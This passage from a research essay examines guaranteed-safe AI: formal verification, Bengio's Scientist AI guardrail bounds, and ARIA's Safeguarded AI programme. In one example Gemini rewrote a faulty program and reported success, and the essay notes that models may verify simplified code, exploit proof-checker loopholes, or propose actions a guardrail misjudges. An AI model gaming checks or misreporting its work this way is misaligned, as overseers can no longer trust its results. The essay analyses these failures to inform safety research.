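A commenter on the 2024 document accepted that AI would automate the proofs, but worried about getting programmers to use verification and about upgrading so much existing infrastructure. Omohundro replied that programmers would only have to ask an AI to do it, though he suspected that big shifts would not come until AI had caused disasters. The commenter has been right so far, since provers have improved roughly on schedule but most of the world's code has stayed the same.

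Goldhaber and Omohundro had called this a "potential positive scenario", so it would be wrong to count it as a failed prediction. But critics object that the two did not commit to the statement that mattered most for safety, so its failure cannot count against them.

### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may not match what people wanted, as with the a² + b² program. Even specialists can miss mistakes in a specification for a long time.

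Symbolic Software (2026) reported in February that the cryptographic library libcrux had an incorrect formal specification of ML-KEM, a US standard for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The specification had computed a different function from the published standard since the first version of the file, in August 2024. A setting made the proof tool accept the relevant component without checking it, while the project's status page listed that component as verified. Completing the proof would have shown only that the code matched the incorrect specification.

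AI makes such mistakes easier to produce and harder to notice. The LessWrong post *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* (2026), written by people who build verified software, describes giving an early version of Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asking for a test of it. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version and reported success. Similarly, a model asked to verify difficult code can simplify the code and verify the simple version, which leaves out the complexity where the bugs were.

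The post also warns that proof checkers can accept false proofs. ACL2, an older proof system, lets users mark code as trusted, and anyone who abuses this can get it to accept that 1 + 1 = 3. Users of another system, Agda, had reported dozens of ways to prove a false statement, nine of which were still unresolved in January 2026. A person would rarely stumble on such a loophole, but developers train models by rewarding them for proofs that pass, which can teach a model to look for one.

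Lean has better protection than most, because several independent programs can check the same proof. De Moura argues that users need to trust only this small core. One commenter under the post knew of no holes in it, but warned that Lean can run arbitrary code while it processes a file. The commenter also writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in them are accidental and not an adversary's work. Models did help write the specifications for the Signal proofs, so human review is that project's most important safeguard.

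The size of that review is encouraging. Nobody has to read all six million lines, because Lean checks them. The agents marked 1 per cent of the code for a second look by a person, and the result depends on about 26,000 lines that people must take on trust. These contain the specifications and a formal description of the processor's instructions, and would fill two or three paperbacks, going by a commenter's estimate under Schneier's post of about 10,000 lines each. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes the same division of labour in general, with the verifier checking the answer and the human checking the question. That is still a lot of dense logic to get right, but specialists can divide it up and argue about it line by line.

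### Better software or safer AI

The Signal project supports one part of the guaranteed-safe programme, the verifier. DeepMind's system accepts an agent's proof only if Lean's core verifies it against the specification that people approved. This is Omohundro's gatekeeper arrangement, and it worked with current AI agents on millions of lines of proof. Critics can no longer argue that the verifier is far off, at least for software.

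There is much less evidence about world models. The proofs about Signal need only a mathematical description of what each processor instruction does. Engineers design processors to follow a written instruction set, so most of that model existed before anyone thought of the proof. The human body and the weather have no such specification. Software is therefore the most favourable case for the method, and success there does little to answer Andrew Dickson's argument about biology and physical machines.

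Tegmark has a more ambitious reason to think vericoding matters for AI safety. He wants people to use their most powerful neural networks to discover new algorithms and knowledge and write them out as verified programs, then run only the programs instead of deploying the networks. If Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, Tegmark says, people would ask him to write the program and then verify it, rather than have him steer the rocket.

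The proposal depends on how much of a network's ability anyone can extract in this way. Tegmark conjectures that the share grows with intelligence, but he offers no measurements. In his view, cats can't write down anything they know, people can write down a modest part, and a system close to superintelligence might write down most of it. The conjecture may be wrong, because a system that knows more may also know more that is hard to describe briefly.

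A sorting program with a complete specification can clearly replace a network that has learned to sort. But nobody can write a formula for what a tumour looks like, so a program that finds tumours in scans could not be specified completely. An AI might write such a program and prove that it never crashes, but the proof would not show that the diagnoses are right. Doctors would have to test the program on patients whose condition they know, as they would with a network. Zac Hatfield-Dodds's view that explicit software will not match machine learning at what it does best is a prediction that many other valuable skills cannot be completely specified either.

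A test of this disagreement would make a better milestone than another rise in benchmark scores. An outside judge could choose 50 tasks that people now give to neural networks, such as reading scans, forecasting demand for electricity and steering a drone. Tegmark's group would have a year to replace each network with a verified program that performs about as well, and the judge would have to agree that each specification covered the danger people cared about. If the group replaced only a few, and did no better the next year with stronger models, there would be good reason to doubt the conjecture.

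## Bengio's Scientist AI and probabilistic safety bounds

A strict proof needs a correct world model, and nobody can write one for a tumour or a pathogen. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2024 framework and took a leading role in ARIA's programme, instead proposes a machine that learns many rival theories of the world and works out how probable each one is given the data. It then calculates an upper limit on the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and a guardrail blocks the action if that limit is too high.

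### The worst theory that is still plausible

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the theories to a committee of wise people in which one member is right but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule the correct theory. If the system instead always acts on the highest risk that any theory predicts, the true risk cannot exceed that prediction. But a large set of theories will nearly always include one that predicts disaster, so the method has to exclude theories that fit the data badly.

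Each theory starts with a prior probability, which rises or falls according to how well the theory predicts the observations. To decide which theories are plausible, the method ranks them from most to least probable and applies a cut-off, α, between 0 and 1. It keeps a theory if the theory's probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. The cautious bound is the highest chance of harm that any remaining theory predicts.

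| Theory | Probability given the data | Running total | Chance of harm it predicts | Stays if α is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1% | 1 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.95 | 5% | 0.263 |
| C | 0.05 | 1.00 | 60% | 0.05 |

In this example, the average chance of harm, weighted by probability, is 4.95 per cent. If α is 0.05 or less, theory C stays and the cautious bound is 60 per cent. If α is between 0.05 and 0.263, C is excluded and the bound is 5 per cent. Above 0.263, only A remains and the bound is 1 per cent, which is lower than the weighted average.

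The paper's main theorem limits the choice of α. Let δ be the chance of error that a user will accept. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the cautious bound, for any action at any time. Suppose A, B and C began with equal priors of one third. For 95 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017, so C stays and the bound is 60 per cent. Setting α to 0.1 would reduce the bound to 5 per cent, but the theorem would support that figure with less than 70 per cent confidence.

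The proof shows that, as data accumulate, the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. As long as it stays above that level, the true theory is among the plausible ones, so the highest forecast among them is at least as high as the true theory's.

A second theorem covers independent observations from an unchanging source. It uses the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm, here C, at 0.03. After enough observations, that theory's forecast is at least as high as the true risk, but the theorem does not specify how many are enough. Bengio and colleagues call the independence assumption unrealistic, and an agent's own actions affect what it observes next.

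Both theorems assume that the true theory is among those considered and has a prior above zero, and that the machine calculates the probabilities exactly. Somebody also has to supply information about what counts as harm.

### The exploding slot machine

The 2024 paper tests the method on a toy problem, a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten random yes-or-no features, and a hidden string of ten bits determines which features pay. A lever's average payout is the number of paying features it has, and individual payouts vary around it. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the agent's pursuit of reward conflicts with safety. A game lasts at most 25 pulls, and the researchers averaged their results over 10,000 games.

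Each guardrail blocks any lever whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeds a chosen limit. One guardrail, included for comparison, uses the true string, which the others are not given. It allowed almost no explosions when the limit was low enough, but many when the limit was 10 per cent. This is expected, because 25 pulls at a 10 per cent risk each give a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion.

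With a guardrail that used the plain average over all theories, there were no explosions at low limits and frequent ones at higher limits. The cautious guardrail blocked almost every lever when α was near 0, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was near 1, it blocked few levers and explosions were common. At values in between, it did about as well as the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

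These results are discouraging because the theorem applies only where the guardrail is least useful. There are 1,024 possible strings, all equally likely at the start, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below 1/1,024. For 95 per cent confidence, α must be below about 0.00005. At larger values of α, the bound held much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer levers. When a lever's true chance of an explosion was 50 per cent, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it.

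### The staged plan

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, turned the idea into a research plan for Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals. In the short term, they would fine-tune an existing frontier model into a guardrail that estimates limits on the harm an action could do. In the long term, they would train a new system from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people may also have picked up human drives. They wanted the best available safeguard to be ready whenever dangerous agents arrived, but they gave no dates for either stage.

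Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to carry out the plan, with $40 million from philanthropists. That August, LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant to develop safety benchmarks and algorithms. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff by July 2026. Its immediate goal was a guardrail that could be attached to existing models, and it had not decided what its final product would be. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) puts LawZero's funding from the Canadian and German governments at CAN$300 million, so a shortage of money no longer explains a lack of tests.

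The main result so far is theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Its training data separate "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Its training never rewards it for how its answers affect the world.

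The Predictor also serves as its own guardrail. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would. Before releasing that figure, the system estimates how likely the answer is to cause harm, compared with giving no answer. This estimate is 30 per cent, so the system withholds the answer.

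### A bound on dangerous training

The central theorem of the 2026 paper concerns the Predictor rather than a single action. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount even behind its guardrail. This probability is at most C × R, where R is the highest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is instead ten billion, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

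Bengio and colleagues argue that C and R are both small, but concede that nobody can compute either directly in practice. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm, and R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. For example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of all 10,000 occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

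The paper says the theorem does not assume independence, and the figure is only an illustration. But real errors often share a cause. If one Predictor in a thousand failed to recognize a certain kind of manipulation, that single defect could produce all 10,000 errors, and R could be close to one in a thousand. The argument for a small R therefore depends on how often such shared defects occur, which would have to be measured by experiment.

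LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the Predictor.

### Missing theories and wrong probabilities

The main objection is that a bound is only as good as the set of theories and the probabilities attached to them. A coin example in the 2024 paper shows what can happen when the set omits the true theory. Suppose somebody keeps tossing a fair coin, but the machine considers only two theories, that it lands heads 70 per cent of the time or 30 per cent. However many tosses it observes, the machine keeps swinging between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

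The 2026 paper responds by including every theory that anyone could write in words, mathematics or computer code, at any length, which should cover every known scientific model. But longer theories get exponentially smaller priors. A true theory 1,000 bits long, about as much information as 125 typed characters, would have a prior of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The 2024 theorem would then give 95 per cent confidence only if α were below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³.

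Because the cut-off is so low, far-fetched theories could block almost any new action. For example, a theory could copy the true one but add 20 bits stating that the proposed action will cause a catastrophe. If nobody has tried the action, no observation contradicts the addition, and the theory keeps about a millionth of the true theory's probability. That is far above the cut-off, so the cautious bound is close to 100 per cent. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among six open problems, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce it.

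The guardrail in the 2026 paper avoids this difficulty by using the Predictor's estimate, which approximates the average over all theories, with a threshold that leaves room for error. One strange theory can no longer make the guardrail reject everything, but the change loses the protection that distinguished the 2024 method. For theories A, B and C, the guardrail would start from about 5 per cent rather than 60.

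The probabilities are the other weak point. No computer can calculate them exactly for so many theories, so a neural network has to estimate them. In the example with α just under 0.017, a network that gave theory C a probability of 0.005 instead of 0.05 would exclude it, and the bound would fall from 60 per cent to 5 per cent. Bengio and colleagues reply that more computing brings the estimates closer to the correct values, and that the system can widen its margins or abstain when the error is large. Their reply resembles the convergence guarantees at levels 6 and 7 of the 2024 framework's scale for verifiers, and it helps today's user only if somebody knows how large the error is.

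A guardrail also has to judge actions that another AI selects. An agent under pressure to complete its tasks may learn to propose exactly the actions whose harm the network underestimates. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem, and the 2026 paper's safety argument doesn't cover adversarial queries. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding partly independent controls around the Predictor. This is sensible, but part of the assurance would then come from those controls instead of the bound.

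### What LawZero has committed itself to

Only one step in the plan has a public date. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first is planned as a guardrail that monitors models such as Claude and Gemini and blocks actions that are too risky. Nobody has said what the demonstration must achieve, so almost any working prototype would meet the deadline. LawZero also has not named an outside evaluator, though the two governments that fund it could ask for one.

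The 2026 paper describes a test that could disprove part of its theory. Researchers would train many Predictors from different random starting points, group them by training error, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but the paper acknowledges that finding none would not confirm it. To use the test, LawZero would first have to commit to a value of R for a particular harm, which the paper leaves to future work.

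As of December 2026, LawZero had published no test of Scientist AI on or beside a frontier model. The experiment on LawZero's research page examines whether open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect changes to their own internal activity, but it does not test the Predictor. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and evaluate core components at scale, which should make a proper test easier.

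As with Omohundro's gatekeeper, the approach does not involve proving anything about the frontier model being supervised. LawZero could use a frontier model as a tool by fine-tuning one to make the estimates, as the 2025 plan suggests. But the 2026 safety case requires a Predictor that does not start from a pre-trained language model, so a successful demonstration with a fine-tuned guardrail would be evidence that the product is useful, but only weak evidence for the theorem.

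Probabilities have one advantage over the convergence promises because people can compare them with actual outcomes. If a guardrail certifies that each of 10,000 independent test actions has at most a 1 per cent chance of harm, about 100 harmful outcomes would be consistent with its figures and 200 would refute them. This count would be direct evidence of whether the guarantee holds, especially if outside attackers chose the actions. The test would work for moderate risks in a simulated company or laboratory, but checking a claimed risk of one in a billion would take far too many trials.

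## ARIA's staged plan of 2024 and its change of course in 2025

LawZero has a date for its first product but has not said what would count as failure. ARIA, the UK government's research funder, began with a much more definite plan, which is the fullest answer any advocate has given to the charge. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme named three claims that sceptics make about guaranteed-safe AI and planned a demonstration to counter each. David Dalrymple, known online as "davidad", designed the programme and directed it for almost three years. He was also the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

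### Three claims and three demonstrations

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, divided the work into three parts.

| Part | What sceptics claim | What would refute them |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world | A tool with which experts who are not mathematicians can write models and specifications of systems such as power grids and epidemics |
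| Machine learning | Even with a specification, it would not be competitive to train an AI system that provably meets it | A trained controller for a complex and important system, tested in simulation, that has proved limits on the probability of harm and outperforms uncertified controllers |
| Applications | Even if such systems existed, nobody would use them, because the economy would adopt mainstream AI | An organization that keeps a safeguarded system in everyday operation |

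The machine-learning demonstration was the hardest because it required a proof as well as a controller that outperformed its competitors, both in normal conditions and in adverse events. A controller that never opened a water-tank valve would have been safe but would have failed this test.

The thesis also says who would judge each part. The application teams would build the benchmarks for the machine-learning team, so that team would not assess its own work, although ARIA would pay both. ARIA would judge the theory by a softer standard, based mainly on how much the researchers built on one another's results and partly on subjective reviews. A group of mathematicians could do well by that standard for years without helping to certify anything.

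A revision of the thesis loosened the machine-learning test. The original plan required sound bounds on the risk, while the revised plan also allowed convergence guarantees if the method searched for worst cases. Convergence guarantees are weaker and may give no reliable figure today.

### The gatekeeper

ARIA's gatekeeper, like Omohundro's, would let an AI act only if a safety proof passed verification. Engineers would build it from copies of a frontier model, adapted for different jobs. One copy would help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and specifications of safety and success. Human teams would then audit both. Engineers would shrink or retrain a second copy until it was simple enough to verify, then use it as the controller. A third would search for proofs that the controller keeps the probability of harm below a set limit in the modelled world, and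 would write each proof as a certificate for a small, verified checker.

In a power grid, for example, the model would describe the lines, the generators and the possible swings in demand. The specification might limit the chance that any line overloads in the next hour. The trained controller would run the grid as long as the verifier could certify its plans. The system would also have a cautious backup and run-time monitoring like those Ammann describes.

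Frontier models are mostly tools in this scheme. The controller is an exception, since the proof would be about a much reduced network that engineers had derived from a frontier model. The plan later moved further towards using the model as a tool. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), an April call for machine-learning teams, describes a powerful AI, kept in a secure box, that produces solutions to specific tasks, each with a certificate that it is the only correct one.

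### Choosing where to test it

Dalrymple listed seven criteria for a test domain. The most useful for judging progress is that the problem should come in a range of sizes. The smallest should be almost trivial, the middle ones tricky or routine for existing methods, the next at the limit of what is practical today, and the largest so hard that solving it would be a "game-changer". For electricity, the sizes might run from one substation to a town, a region and a whole country. Critics could then see how far up the range the certificates reached, which would answer much of the complaint that success on toy problems is little evidence of success on large ones.

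Two other criteria exclude the cases that worried Andrew Dickson most. The science must be settled and the relevant quantities measurable, and small errors in the starting data must not cause large errors in the predictions. The effect of a new virus on a human body fails at least the first criterion. Dalrymple wanted problems that are hard because they have "a lot of moving parts". This was a reasonable way to start, but even a complete success would not answer Dickson's argument about biology.

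The remaining criteria concern usefulness. Poor reliability should be the reason AI is not used in the field now, and automation should be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Controllers or forecasts should already exist for comparison, and the team should have a plan for handling any bias in the data.

Dalrymple aimed to show a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain by the end of the programme. The system would have to perform better and be more robust than existing operations, and the domain had to be one where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. The domains he considered included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimizing clinical trials and allocating channels in mobile-phone networks.

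### Why one narrow success was supposed to matter

A safer way to run a grid does not stop anyone from building dangerous AI, but Dalrymple thought it could help indirectly by changing what rival developers believe about the cost of being careful. His thesis includes a simple model in which two rivals each choose between a mainstream route and a safe one. On the safe route, developers use very powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the most dangerous period is over, and give up most of the profits in the meantime.

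The cost depends on how long that period lasts and how much the safe systems earn during it. The model discounts future value by 5.33 per cent a year, a US interest rate at the time. At that rate, the first ten years account for about 41 per cent of all future value. If safe systems earn 17 per cent of what unconstrained AI would earn in those years, and later earnings are unaffected, the safe route keeps 59 + 0.17 × 41, or about 66 per cent of the total.

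| | Years needed | Earnings meanwhile, as a share of unconstrained AI's | Total value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people believed in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% |
| What they would believe after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% |
| What Dalrymple expected to be true after a successful programme | 10 | 17% | 66% |

Dalrymple argues that somebody with no firm view should put the chance of an accident at 50 per cent. A developer who abandons the safe route while the rival stays on it will almost certainly win the race, but if an accident is worth 0 and success with unconstrained AI is worth 1, the expected value is only about 0.5. Staying on the safe route is therefore better if it keeps more than half of the total value. If the safe route yields 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's value, a delay of 14 years keeps 51 per cent of the total and a delay of 15 years keeps 49 per cent. This matches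 the condition in the thesis that the safe route must take less than 15 years and yield more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's value.

Meeting the condition would make cooperation rational but would not guarantee it. In this situation, which game theorists call a stag hunt, each side does best by cooperating if the other cooperates and by racing if the other races. Each side therefore has to believe that the other is convinced, which is why Dalrymple wanted a public demonstration and a worldwide scientific consensus as well as a working method.

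The delay also matters far more than the earnings in the calculation, so a programme that was slow to prove its point would have undermined its own strategic case. For a delay of 15 years, raising the earnings from nothing to 5 per cent adds less than three percentage points to the total.

### The call of June 2025

ARIA planned to award £18 million to a single UK non-profit organization for the whole machine-learning part of the programme. It set aside £1 million to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote proposals. ARIA published the main call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), on 25 June, with applications due by 1 October.

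Applicants had to propose a numerical measure for each of four objectives: building world models, reasoning consistently with them, verifying safety and training controllers. For each measure, they had to establish a baseline with off-the-shelf tools and forecast how the figures would change over two years, through both their own work and general improvements in AI.

That forecast would have dealt with a problem that affects most claims of progress in this field, which is that some of the improvement would have happened anyway. Few research programmes estimate that share in advance. Suppose an off-the-shelf model can certify 20 per cent of a set of test plans, and ordinary progress would raise this to 60 per cent by the end of 2027. A team that reached 65 per cent by then would seem to have more than tripled the score, but it would have contributed only five percentage points.

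The call also gave five delivery dates for the rest of the programme, from May 2026 to the end of 2027. Applicants had to propose milestones for the machine-learning work. ARIA and the winning team were to finalize those milestones at the start of the project, but the project never began.

### The decision to stop

ARIA never chose a team. Dalrymple explained why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025. He said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by the evaluation group METR had also exceeded expectations. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable to him, because he expected many of the abilities it would develop to arrive soon "by default".

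Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not select nobody. He had not thought of ending the selection early until ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. The April call had warned applicants that ARIA might fund no team, but only if it lacked confidence in all of them. In the interview, Dalrymple spoke about the value of the work and did not discuss how strong the applicants were.

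ARIA changed its plans for applications next. ARIA (2024) had offered £5.4 million for ten teams to study what users need, with a second phase of £8.4 million about a year later. In 2026, ARIA cancelled the second phase for cyber-physical systems (those in which software controls or responds to physical equipment) and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the applications were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA wrote that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Once anyone can use such models through a chat service, showing a safer alternative does less to reduce the risk.

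Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, became its director in the spring of 2026, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. She rewrote the thesis that May. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that the programme also changed course because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, and ARIA has moved the £18 million into tools that let AI agents produce verified software, models and designs. Ammann kept the end date of December 2027.

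### What survived and what ARIA has delivered

The five dates in the June call fared as follows.

| Date | Promise | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | The machine-learning team approves the requirements for the software and its interfaces | Lapsed in this form, since there is no such team |
| July 2026 | ARIA picks two to four application areas for full products | Cancelled with the second application phase |
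| September 2026 | The theorists hand over a full definition of the language for models, specifications and proofs | Kept as an aim; in July, Dalrymple still expected it in September |
| August to September 2027 | Developers finish the software and pass its upkeep to the machine-learning organization | Development continues, but the code needs another home |
| End of 2027 | Application teams deliver products or real pilots in their fields | Replaced by work on cybersecurity, though some early projects continue |

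The theory has advanced furthest. In August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of theory teams showed 22 funded projects, 15 active and seven closed. Together they are supposed to produce one dissertation-length definition of a mathematical language in which engineers can combine many kinds of model. A grid operator, for example, might need differential equations for the current, probabilities for the weather and step-by-step logic for the switches. No existing language handles all of these well in a single proof. By November, the programme's funding page did not mention a finished definition.

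Individual results have also appeared. *Mathematical foundations for symmetric programming and reasoning* (2026) acknowledges a Safeguarded AI grant. Ammann's reading list includes an April 2026 paper by two of the funded theorists, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, on combining stability proofs for the parts of a system. Work of this kind could eventually help with scaling, because nobody can check every joint state of a large system, but its immediate audience is other mathematicians.

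In July 2026, Dalrymple said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Alignment with Awakening*, 2026) that most of the funding had so far gone into theory, and that there was no world-modelling tool an outsider could try. Programmers had begun to write Kolm, a shared database that checks proofs piece by piece as many AI agents build them, and planned to let it exchange proofs with Lean. He thought the programme was on track to have useful tools by the end of 2027, as originally planned.

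In the best-documented application project, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of the processes, and identified promising uses, as ARIA had asked of the first phase. The project gives some evidence against the sceptics' first claim, since the team could at least model part of a messy industry. ARIA has not reported a safety certificate for a working supply chain or a comparison with companies' current methods.

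In *Safeguarded AI*, Vilkinsons (2026), HASH's chief executive, writes that the company is developing and testing tools with industrial partners. He accepts that fine-tuning frontier models is no longer a prerequisite for using the programme's mathematics. But he notes that the new thesis moves away from training AI to build world models, and says HASH will keep investing in this because the question still matters. HASH sells modelling software, so it has a commercial interest in that view, but it is also one of the few participants to have tried the modelling on a real industry.

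### How Dalrymple's views changed

Dalrymple still thinks the original method could work. When he sketched it in 2022, he expected it to take five to ten years, which others thought far too fast. The AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy told him it would take 30 to 60. Dalrymple has kept to his estimate, which gives a date between 2027 and 2032, but now considers that too late, because the method would already have to be ready to prevent the deployment of an extremely dangerous superintelligence.

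He also no longer assumes that the main developers would agree to use it. His reason is a Chinese project, reported at the end of 2025, to replace the advanced chip-making machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. He thinks the project makes an agreement to slow down irrational for many of the players. This cannot easily explain ARIA's decision on the £18 million, which it had made that autumn on other grounds.

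His estimate of the risk has fallen too. The Cognitive Revolution reports that he put the chance of catastrophe from AI between 70 and 80 per cent in 2022 and now puts it below 5 per cent. In his 2024 model, that change alone would almost rule out cooperation. If the chance of an accident is 5 per cent, a developer who breaks away can expect 95 per cent of the total value, so the safe route must keep more than that. Even with earnings of 12 per cent in the meantime, the safe route could then last little more than a year. His overall estimate is not quite the same quantity as the model's accident risk, but he makes the same point himself. He says governments and companies would cooperate easily if everyone knew the danger was very high, and he thinks the perceived danger is falling.

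The 12 per cent is the top of Dalrymple's estimate of how much the strictest version of the method could do. He thinks tasks with a provably unique best answer generate between 5 and 12 per cent of GDP, if people add up to about 50 tie-breaking rules to each specification. A commenter on Ammann's 2025 post had asked for such a number. It is below the 17 per cent in the thesis, and Dalrymple did not explain on the podcast how he arrived at it. Somebody could test it by trying to write the specifications for a sample of occupations.

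He also suggested that a complete world model would involve thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with AI assistance, auditing a formal version of scientific knowledge about the Earth. Such a model might support a proof that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1 per cent, though it would not predict the weather years ahead. He thinks this is possible because the best scientific theories are short, even where the designs and proofs that rest on them are very complicated. This is a serious answer to critics who say that world models only move the uncertainty elsewhere, but the effort would be far larger than anything ARIA could finish by 2027.

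Dalrymple now expects many AI systems to be well aligned and some to go rogue. In his new plan, the well-aligned systems use formal proofs to show one another that their work is reliable, and together they defend against the rogue ones. His confidence comes from years of questioning new models to see whether they are becoming wise. In a January 2026 dialogue, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he said he was tempted to return to an early belief, since retracted, in a "natural attractor in mind-space". He admits that he cannot pass his evidence on to anyone else, so outsiders can hardly test his new view, although his earlier plan was the most testable in the field.

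### Evidence or retreat

ARIA presents the change as good management. Its *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that directors usually serve three years, which pushes them to cut projects that are not working and put more into promising ones. On this view, Dalrymple made a prediction about AI progress, saw that it was wrong and gave up the largest single award in his plan, which is something critics accuse advocates of never doing. The June call had asked applicants how much they would add to general progress, and he concluded that they would add too little.

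Events since then support part of that judgement. General-purpose models have proved properties of widely used libraries, and AI agents have written millions of lines of proof about Signal's code. A specialized team that began training proof-search models in January 2026 would probably have struggled to stay ahead of them. There is much less evidence that the other abilities have arrived by default. Nobody has shown that an off-the-shelf model can build a trustworthy world model of a grid, or train a certified controller that outperforms uncertified ones.

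Along with the training, ARIA dropped the demonstration that was meant to refute the claim that provably safe systems cannot compete. Better frontier models make that demonstration easier, but it is still needed. Without spending the £18 million, ARIA could still have published a benchmark, such as a simulated grid in several sizes, and invited anyone to beat the best uncertified controller using any model available. It chose not to hold the contest in any form, so the sceptics' second claim is no closer to being refuted than it was in 2024.

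The best defence of that choice is that ARIA wanted the demonstration to persuade rivals to cooperate, and if they will not cooperate whatever it shows, the money may do more good in cybersecurity. This is a fair reason for a funder with limited time. But the hypothesis that progress has falsified, according to ARIA, was about the public release of dangerous models. Neither that result nor the failure of international agreement shows whether a world model, a specification and a verifier can make a powerful AI system safe to use.

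Nobody had started work on the method's hardest test when ARIA changed course, so the method did not fail it. It would also be wrong to say that ARIA stopped because it saw failure coming. The critics do have a good case that the new thesis is harder to fail than the old one, because its target moves with the technology. Ammann defines success as "credible proof points" and plans to keep adjusting what counts as ambitious while AI improves. She also expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends. This approach is sensible for a manager facing uncertain progress.

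One of the original demonstrations can still be tested on schedule, and could fail, because ARIA's tools are due by the end of 2027. It would test the sceptics' first claim, that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. An outside judge could then give the tools to engineers who are not mathematicians and ask them to model a system they run, starting from a draft with a few planted errors. If the engineers could not produce a model that their colleagues accept, or missed most of the errors, the sceptics would be right on that point too.

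## ARIA's eight-week cybersecurity trials of 2026

ARIA's tools are not due until the end of 2027, but its cybersecurity projects, which replaced planned work on power grids and supply chains, are tested every eight weeks. Small teams use AI to build and verify a piece of critical software, and a separate team then tries to break it. As in the bet on the lock, people attack the object that the proof describes.

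### From gatekeepers to stronger defences

After ARIA dropped its machine-learning award in 2025, Nora Ammann rebuilt the programme around the fact that AI agents now write software much faster than people can check it. In her May 2026 thesis, she calls for fleets of agents to produce verified components for critical systems, and she describes progress in terms of scope and scale. Scope is the range of systems that people can model and verify, which grows from simple programs to programs that run many processes at once, and then to systems with random events, moving machinery or neural networks. Scale is how close the verified result comes to real use, from a toy example to software that programmers keep changing and attackers keep probing. The proofs about Signal were narrow in scope, since they covered only software, but large in scale. Ammann sets no target for either measure.

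Strengthening society's defences replaced early international agreement on gatekeepers as the aim, and it does not depend on rivals' consent. A hospital with a verified network gateway is safer whichever company's model an attacker uses. But this approach leaves the owner of a dangerous AI to decide whether to contain it.

Cybersecurity came first because it is urgent and suits the method. ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals cites a 27-year-old flaw that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Ammann argues that better bug-finding helps attackers and defenders about equally, but that defenders also need time to install each fix. A proof could instead rule out a whole class of bugs at once.

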